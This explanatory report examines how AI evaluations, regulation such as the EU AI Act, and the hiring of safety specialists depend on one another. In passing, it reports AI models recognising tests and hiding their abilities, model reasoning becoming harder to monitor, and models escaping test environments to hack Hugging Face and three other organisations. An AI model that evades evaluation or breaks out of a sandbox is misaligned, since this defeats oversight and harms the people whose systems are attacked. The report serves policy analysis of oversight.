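# How AI evaluations, regulation and the supply of safety specialists depend on one another

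## What are the three levers, and what does it mean for one to depend on another?

AI evaluations, regulation and the training of AI safety specialists are three ways, here called levers, to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Those risks include misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. A law that requires safety tests needs tests and people who can run them, and those people need developers to give them access to their systems. Governments, charitable funders and people choosing a career have limited money and time, so they often ask which lever does the most good. That comparison treats the levers as rivals and can obscure how they depend on one another.

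### How each lever lowers risk

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. Most of the evaluations discussed here test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. One prominent kind tests for dangerous capabilities. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives models computer-security tasks of graded difficulty and records how many they complete. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. Newer models have since done better. In 2026 the Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter,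 with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

A number like that gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have between a worrying capability appearing in a closed model and the same capability becoming free to download, but it lowers risk only if somebody uses the time. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it expected them to bring voluntary improvements to products and a clearer understanding of AI capabilities inside government. Companies would still have to choose to make those improvements, and officials would have to act on what they learned.

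Regulation means binding public rules on AI developers and a body able to enforce them. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. In its original text, *Article 55* requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, models capable enough to cause harm across a whole society) to evaluate those models. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers must also mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps the fine for an intentional or negligent breach at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The same fines apply to a developer that refuses to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation. Such regulation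 lowers risk by making carelessness expensive, including for developers who would never have volunteered for a test.

Voluntary commitments fall outside this definition, however detailed they are. In September 2026 leading US companies made a safety pact with the White House. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their tools do not break into systems in unintended ways, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Two months later, the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the administration had not said how it would monitor these commitments.

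The safety talent pool is everyone able to do technical or policy work on AI safety, whether they already have such a job or are looking for one. Research fellowships enlarge the pool by having newcomers spend some months on a project alongside more experienced colleagues. The AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact works similarly. Its summer 2026 cohort produced *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which examines the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding duty to evaluate on model developers.

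The route from a fellowship to lower risk is the longest of the three. The fellow must learn to do the work, the work must reach a regulator or a testing body, and that body must change what developers do. Any of these steps can fail. A published paper is good evidence that a cohort can do useful research, but it isn't evidence of whether its members found jobs where they could continue.

### The bodies that recur

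Five organisations come up repeatedly.

- The EU AI Office sits within the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists its tools: it can evaluate models, request information from developers and apply sanctions.
- The UK AI Security Institute studies the risks of advanced AI for the government, and develops and tests ways to reduce them. It has belonged to the Cabinet Office since the reorganisation that the Cabinet Office set out in *Machinery of Government changes* in July 2026.
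- CAISSI is the new name of the American centre until recently called CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national-security risks.
- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a donation-funded nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
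- Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned objectives. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

### Three meanings of "depends"

"Regulation depends on evaluations" can mean at least three things, and each leads to a different conclusion about where to spend.

In the strictest sense, A depends on B if A cannot work without B. Regulation depends on evaluations in this sense wherever the law requires developers to test their models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should consist of, and leaves developers to work it out while the methods are still in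 dispute. If no credible protocol existed for some risk, nobody could tell a compliant developer from a non-compliant one. The duty to report serious incidents, which is in the same article, does not depend on evaluations in this way because it can operate without any capability test.

More often, A works without B but works better with it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, receives models before release under voluntary agreements and has tested many of them. But in a letter published in September 2026, it wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, also referred to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. The institute later confirmed, through the AI minister,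 that it was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A legal right of access would probably have made the institute's position more secure. The EU has such a right. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Commission may request access to a model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and must state the fines for refusal in its request. It is harder to judge how much a similar British law would have helped, because the reported pressure came from the American government, which a British statute cannot bind.

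A can also depend on B through timing, when A is easier to build once B exists. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article on the Labour Party news site LabourList, proposed the AI Security Institute as the regulator for a future British AI law because it already had the technical expertise. The institute has also made other steps easier. In November 2026, its assessment of the growing risks informed the Prime Minister's call for international guardrails, and 10 Downing Street announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* that the institute would publish proposed international standards for discussion.

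Making a step easier does not guarantee that anyone takes it. The same LabourList article complained that the government had promised binding regulation in its manifesto but had introduced no bill more than a year after taking office. B is also not always needed first. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding statement from 2023, held that governments needed to understand the technology better before they could develop effective policy and regulation. The EU passed its Act the following year, while evaluation methods were still unsettled. Lawmakers can evidently write rules before the methods are settled, though those rules may not be effective.

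A funder would act differently on each meaning of "depend". If a rule cannot work without tests, some minimum of testing has to exist, but it doesn't follow that a tenth testing team is worth funding. If legal access makes tests work better, each improvement in the law may improve them further. And if a regulator is easier to build on top of a testing institute, it makes sense to fund the institute early, even when no law is expected.

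### Marginal value, complements, substitutes and bottlenecks

In economic terms, the marginal value of a lever is the gain from one more unit of it, given the present amounts of all three. A lever can have a high total value but a low marginal value. For example, testing as a whole may be indispensable even if one more test of a familiar kind would change nobody's mind.

Two levers are complements if more of one raises the value of adding to the other. For example, an extra evaluator in a regulator's office is worth more when the office can demand source code than when it has to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Two levers are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of adding to the other, as could happen if voluntary testing became so thorough that a legal duty to test added little. The same two levers may be complements in one country and substitutes in another, or change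 from one to the other as the amount of each changes.

The bottleneck is the lever whose shortage currently limits what all three achieve together, and it varies from place to place. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, called growing the team with excellent researchers and engineers the "central constraint" on METR's work, and added that fundraising partly limits recruitment because AI companies pay so much. She was writing a fundraising appeal, so her claim calls for some caution, but competing with AI companies for the same people is a plausible problem for any evaluator.

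CAISSI seems to have a different problem, a lack of authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written before the centre's name changed, reported that it had a reputation for some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies had a legal duty to listen to it. Another gifted researcher there would improve the tests, but would be much less certain to change what happens to a model afterwards. The article also lists money among the centre's shortages, so authority may not be the only bottleneck.

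### The six dependences

Each lever can depend on each of the other two, so there are six possible dependencies. Each cell in the table describes what the lever on the left needs from the lever at the top.

| | From evaluations | From regulation | From the safety talent pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations need** | – | Secure access to models, and someone with a duty to act on results | Researchers who can design, run and interpret tests |
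| **Regulation needs** | Tests that make a legal duty checkable | – | Technical and legal staff for the regulator |
| **The safety talent pool needs** | Research problems and jobs at testing bodies | Posts that legal duties create | – |

The evidence is stronger for some cells than for others. Regulators' need for skilled people is fairly clear. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring scheme for national AI policies, gives its top mark for resources and expertise only to policies that guarantee long-term funding, require specific high-level expertise and include plans to recruit, retain and train staff. A regulator can also hire some of this expertise from outside. METR, for example, has a contract to help the EU AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. The regulator relies on an evaluator here, and the evaluator gets a small part of its income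 from work that a law created.

Evaluators also clearly need access to the models they test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists this access and the computing power to run tests among the resources an evaluation depends on. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, because some recent incidents arose earlier in development and tests of the finished model could not have caught them. Evaluators depend only partly on law for access, since developers can grant it voluntarily and often do. But developers can also limit that access or stop using outside evaluators altogether, as the Associated Press observed.

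Access is also no use if nobody acts on the results. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without the power to act on its findings. Some designers of such bodies now plan for these needs together. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats legislation, access to proprietary information and evaluators' expertise as parts of one scheme for outside bodies that would check AI systems.

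The bottom row of the table is the least certain. People can learn AI safety, and do useful work in it, without a regulator or a testing institute to hire them. Without such an employer, they mainly lack somewhere to apply the work, and that depends on many kinds of institutions, including universities and AI companies.

### Two claims to test

Some people conclude from these dependences that ranking the levers separately is misleading. A funder who ranks regulation first and talent third assumes that the value of each lever doesn't depend on how much of the others already exists. That assumption is wrong if the levers are strong complements.

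The further claim is that money and people should therefore go into a balanced portfolio, which neglects none of the levers and which funders judge by its combined result. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, made a related case in a guide to AI safety strategies updated in June 2025. It argued that many strategies work better together and that spreading effort across them insures against mistaken forecasts. Its examples were broad strategies such as international deterrence and societal resilience, so more work is needed to show that the argument applies to evaluations, regulation and talent.

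BlueDot's two reasons can also support different ways of dividing effort. Insurance against mistaken forecasts can favour spreading effort even among levers that have no effect on one another. Interdependence may instead favour concentration, because when the other levers depend on one that is the bottleneck, that is a reason to spend the next euro on it. So a balanced portfolio could be a mistake even if ranking the levers separately is misleading.

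## What does regulation need from evaluations?

A regulator can enforce a duty on AI developers only if it can say which models the duty covers, what the developer has to measure, which result breaks the rule and what evidence would justify a penalty. Any of these steps may need a test, though some need one much more than others. The EU's AI Act is a useful example because all the steps are now in force. The Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

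### Which models the rule covers

The Act's heaviest duties for such models apply only to those with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which must be established with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative.

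Developers can estimate that total without testing the model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Another method starts from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that the two kinds of estimate can differ by up to a factor of two. The model in this example could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the method.

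Lawmakers used training compute as a stand-in for capability because a rule based only on capability tests would require developers to test a model to find out whether they had to test it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and says that a model's full abilities may be better understood after its release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Compute also rises with cost, so the threshold mostly exempts small companies.

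But the correlation has weakened. Erben and colleagues point out that newer models gain ability by computing for longer while they answer a question, which the training total doesn't include. Better algorithms also produce the same ability from less training. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a capable model trained with relatively little compute, and catch a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, warned in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The European Commission says in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* that the threshold is under review, but the legal text still had the original figure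 on 27 July 2026.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. Their main reason was that a regulator can properly evaluate only a limited number of models, and they thought the threshold worked best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced. This is a sensible way to ration scarce testing, but it isn't an estimate of the point at which models become dangerous.

Tests become relevant again when somebody disputes the presumption. A developer above the threshold can use its model's capabilities to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. This is hard to do early on, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has begun. The Commission can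 also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. A report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a more direct method, which uses a statistical technique called principal components analysis to combine scores from a diverse set of benchmarks into a simple capability measure that can identify the most advanced models.

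### What the developer has to measure

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols", which European standards bodies are supposed to supply eventually. Until they do, developers may rely on a code of practice or show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

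The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills the gap for companies that choose to sign it. A signatory identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market, and run lighter tests at set points along the way. The analysis combines model evaluations with other evidence, such as incident records, forecasts and reviews of the training data.

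The Code also sets standards for how thorough tests must be. A weak test can make a capable model look harmless, for example if the tester gives it too little computing time or withholds tools that a real attacker would have. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, match the resources of likely misusers, and minimise deception by the model during the test.

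Every signatory has to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and the evaluation of manipulation as still in its early stages. The same legal duty is therefore easier to enforce for cyberattacks than for manipulation. The paper also cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of which cover only a very specific behaviour.

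### What result counts as a breach

The Act does not set a score above which a model is illegal. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own risk tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance. A company therefore can't relax its standard just before a launch.

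This leaves several ways to break the rules, each requiring different proof. If a company skipped an evaluation, the regulator could tell from its records. If it released a model above its own limit, the regulator would need a test result it trusted. If the company had set the limit far too high, no test could settle the matter, because the dispute would be about how much risk the public should bear. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still object to a signatory's choices.

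In the opinion article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's account of its GPT-6 Astra model, which sometimes refused a dangerous task during capability tests. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. That choice makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous capability and more likely to report one that doesn't exist. Martino Lena finds it defensible but objects that companies don't have to present it as a value judgement. She proposes a public list of the points where developers make such choices, so that the AI Office can compare them. The list would make weak standards easier to spot, but someone would still have to decide what to do about them.

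### What evidence supports a penalty

The European Commission can start by demanding documents and information under *Article 91*, and it can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Like the fine for refusing access to a model, this fine doesn't require anyone to show that the model is dangerous.

Getting a model changed is harder. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request safeguards where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The law depends most directly on a test here. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can fine it, and the fine then depends on the evaluation behind the request. The same article allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", without naming an evaluation as a condition, but a recall without strong test evidence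 would probably be hard to defend.

The company gets several chances to challenge the evidence. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A method that persuades researchers may still be rejected if other experts can show that a small change in the set-up reverses the result. Many cases may never get that far, because the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

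California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies less on tests. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike the EU's law, SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model or order its recall. A prosecutor could prove most violations with documents and witnesses, but a company that runs poor tests, describes them honestly and follows a weak framework may not break the law.

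### How a rule inherits the errors of its test

Suppose a regulator has 10 models to check, 3 of them dangerous. Its test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. If the regulator bans every flagged model, it will on average block 2.4 dangerous models (3 × 0.8), let 0.6 dangerous ones through (3 × 0.2) and block 0.7 safe ones (7 × 0.1). Higher fines would change these numbers only if they led someone to improve the test.

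The averages don't show how often the test misses at least one dangerous model. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so at least one would pass in almost half of such groups.

The table compares this test with two alternatives. In one, the regulator runs two such tests and acts if either flags the model. In the other, some dangerous models recognise the test and hide their abilities, which cuts the catch rate to 40 percent. All the figures are illustrative.

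| | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Chance that at least one dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 49% |
| Two independent tests | 2.88 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 12% |
| One test that some models recognise | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 94% |

A second test helps a lot here, though it nearly doubles the number of false alarms. It helps only if its errors differ from the first test's, and a model that detects one test may well detect the other. The compute threshold also adds errors. If one of the three dangerous models falls below it and nobody designates that model, the developer has no duty to test it, however good the tests are.

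The share of dangerous models matters too. If only 10 in every 100 models were dangerous, the same test would produce 8 correct flags and 9 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. For a catastrophic risk, a regulator might still accept that error rate and use a flag as a reason to investigate further, but a flag would be a poor basis for an automatic ban.

### Whether current tests can carry this weight

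A test supports a legal decision only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would in use. Rost (2026) says in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internals and training logs doesn't solve the problem. The paper compares six ways of governing AI and takes this finding from earlier research, so it doesn't show how often a regulator's test would fail. A regulator needs to know that rate to tell which row of the table describes the test.

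Evaluators could read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts and look for signs that it has recognised the test. This check may be getting weaker. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor reliably. The company released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to act as intended, as the main safeguard. Measuring alignment well is therefore more important, but it is difficult if the model behaves better when observed.

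The Future of Life Institute notes that developers report "pass@5" results in some tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These results count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous capability, because an attacker can also try again. But reliable safety depends on a model's worst performance rather than its best, so pass@5 is the wrong way to measure it.

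A good average score can hide the rare failures that matter most for safety. If a safeguard blocks 98 percent of harmful requests, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98^50). A law that requires only a high average score would therefore allow a safeguard that a patient attacker can usually defeat. Vanschoren recommends adding red-teaming, in which experts search for failures, and continued monitoring after release, because skilled adversaries can get around fixed benchmarks.

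### Rules that need little capability testing

These weaknesses are a good argument for rules that don't rely on capability tests. A regulator can check whether a company has secured its servers without knowing how well the model writes malware.

| Rule | What the regulator or court checks | Role of capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on release above a risk tier | Whether the model exceeds the tier | Essential |
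| Duty to evaluate | Whether the developer used sound methods | Essential, since the duty is to test |
| Compute threshold | Chips, training time, model size and data | None at first, but useful in disputes |
| Incident reporting | Whether the company reported what happened | None |
| Security | Protection of the model and its servers | Little, except to decide how strict to be |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether the employer retaliated | None |
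| Liability | Harm, cause and the developer's care | Sometimes, to show what it could foresee |

Some of these rules also make up for things that tests miss. Employees may know about an unreported training run or an omitted result, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for them. Incident reports come from real use, so a model that behaves well only in tests can't easily distort them. The Code requires companies to prepare for incident reporting, because the relevant records may be lost or scattered by the time a company notices an incident. Security rules reduce the harm from theft even if nobody has measured exactly what the stolen model can do.

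But incident reporting and liability mostly work after something has gone wrong. The prospect of paying damages can make a developer more careful beforehand, though less so if the harm could exceed the company's assets. Rost argues that disclosure works well when the obstacle is a trade secret but is less effective when the AI system games its own evaluation. The public will still be misinformed even if the company publishes that evaluation's result in full and in good faith.

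Governments therefore have a strong case for introducing rules on security, reporting and whistleblowers now, because these rules don't depend on tests. The case for doing without tests is weaker when a government must decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, which is the most important decision before a release. A government could instead restrict all models above a certain amount of compute, but it would then treat safe and dangerous models alike.

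### Whether law must wait for better tests

The AI Act has already prompted work on measurement. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's research centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts to help put the Act's rules for general-purpose models into practice. Their six reports include the studies by Erben and colleagues and by Vanschoren, as well as the proposal for a combined capability score. It is hard to know how much of this work would have happened anyway, but the questions came directly from the legal text. The Code adds a continuing incentive, because signatories must keep up with the state of the art.

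Acting early has drawbacks. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that a statute can create a duty but leave later rules to set out how it works, and that the EU's system depends on technical standards that are still incomplete. Vanschoren warns that classifying models too broadly could especially burden smaller developers, while classifying them too narrowly would leave serious dangers unaddressed.

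An early measure can also stop being useful. Erben and colleagues expect each definition of training compute to encourage designs that technically comply with the rule but avoid its purpose. Article 51 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary. That works only if someone keeps producing better measures and the Commission adopts them.

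Lawmakers can reasonably impose duties to test, report and secure models while the science is unsettled, since those duties help produce the missing evidence. Automatic bans based on a single score need much better tests. As a middle course, a regulator can respond to a worrying result with more testing or a temporary restriction, which limits the damage from a false alarm without ignoring the warning.

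## What do regulators and evaluators need from the talent pool?

A regulator with clear legal power and a good test still needs people to decide what to request from a company, run the test and defend the result. Lawyers and administrators can do part of this work. The rest requires people who know how companies build and test frontier models, and most of them work for those companies.

### The work that needs specialists

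Regulators need specialists even to write a workable standard. A duty to use "state-of-the-art" tests means little until someone decides how many attempts and which tools the model gets, and how much computing time the tester must use. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that setting compute thresholds, or specifying what makes a system auditable, takes people who understand model training and deployment in detail.

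Specialists also have to judge safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a company might argue that its model failed a set of laboratory-planning tasks, so it can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and that a filter would block such requests anyway. A reviewer has to ask whether the testers tried hard enough, whether the tasks resemble the real obstacles and whether one clever prompt could defeat the filter. Someone without the technical background could do little more than check that the document is complete.

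Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts. Commissioning a test takes less labour than running one, but someone still has to choose the tester, specify the access and notice if the test goes wrong. In 2026, Anthropic's testing partner Irregular misconfigured an environment that was supposed to be simulated. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, this gave the Claude model real internet access, and the model broke into the systems of three organisations.

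Finally, a company that disagrees with a regulator can bring its own experts. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, warns of "information capture". Companies can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share only the evidence that suits them. A regulator that can't do its own analysis then bases its decisions on the company's data.

### How many people the EU AI Office has

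The EU AI Office has grown quickly. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). In June 2026 the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140. More than 40 were in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

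Later counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. Stan (2026) gave a figure of 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on a Politico article, gave 37. A Commission official gave the fullest breakdown in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026): 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

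Most of the difference between "140" and "36" therefore arises because the first figure covers the whole Office and the second only one unit. The gap between "more than 40" in June and 36 to 38 in July is harder to explain. Some people may have left, or Virkkunen may have counted temporary staff or unfilled posts.

Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed 38 additional posts for the Office and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, although the news agency AP reported that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people. The European Commission (2026) also expects about 40 openings for contract staff over 2027, mainly in the safety and compliance units, including technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them could count the same jobs twice.

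If all 38 posts went to those two units, their combined staff would rise from 72 to 110. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 for at least 200 in the two units. It's hard to know which target is right until the Office has completed a few full investigations.

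The current staff is small for the range of work. If half of the safety unit's 38 people spent all their time assessing models, each of the four risks that the EU's code of practice specifies for models with systemic risk would have fewer than five specialists to cover every developer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible, though it leaves less time for a smaller company whose model turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous.

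Some important posts stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the head of the whole Office also ran it. In January 2026, according to tportal, the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the post, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in September 2025. The Office has since filled it, apparently with Professor Abate, whom the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes as a specialist in the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

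### What the Office has done with its powers

The Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and began using them within weeks. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, but an article on the legal site Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. There may have been more than one batch, though neither article mentions this.

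One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that its recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, notes that the Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

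A harder case had already appeared in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed the three break-ins by Claude. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October and that the Office sent both companies questions. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek.

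In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Office has shown that it can question companies quickly, but in these two cases it has not yet proved a breach or imposed a penalty.

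Critics find this too slow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Voss as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises a New York Times investigation which found that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

But a larger staff might not have produced a fine by December. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules apply once such a model affects the EU market, but the companies could challenge that reading in court. President Trump has also put pressure on the Commission by accusing it of targeting US companies.

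After the main duties of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, took effect, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, although the enforcement team was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on years of competition cases. Four months without a fine is therefore weak evidence that the AI Office lacks people. A case in which the Office had the legal power to test a model but no one available to do it would be stronger evidence.

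### Why public bodies struggle to hire

The most obvious obstacle is pay. Recent vacancies at the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn packages above $1 million, according to Transformer. Fixed EU pay scales leave managers little room to offer more. American agencies face a similar limit. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from an advocacy group close to the Trump administration, puts the top of the ordinary federal scale at $195,200 and median pay for a software engineer at an AI company at more than $500,000.

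Some people accept the lower pay. Simon Möller left Google for the AI Office's safety unit, and Friederike Grosse-Holz joined it from the UK's AI Security Institute. The US Tech Force, a federal programme for technologists who serve one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. Few of them are likely to be from experts in frontier AI, but a well-known programme with a fixed term can apparently attract people who would not apply for an ordinary vacancy.

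Slow procedures lose some of the people who do apply. Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Agencies in the United States can use faster routes for AI specialists, but even these routinely take three to six months, as the Institute for Law & AI found in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, its November 2025 report on bringing outside experts into government during a crisis. Each route also has its own limits:

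| US hiring route | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the expert's employer can share the cost | Excludes companies that operate for profit |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private companies | The expert may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Fewer restrictions on the work | No way to share the cost |

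The agency must therefore pay the whole salary if it uses the route with the fewest restrictions on the work. The route that lets it share the cost excludes the companies where much of the expertise is.

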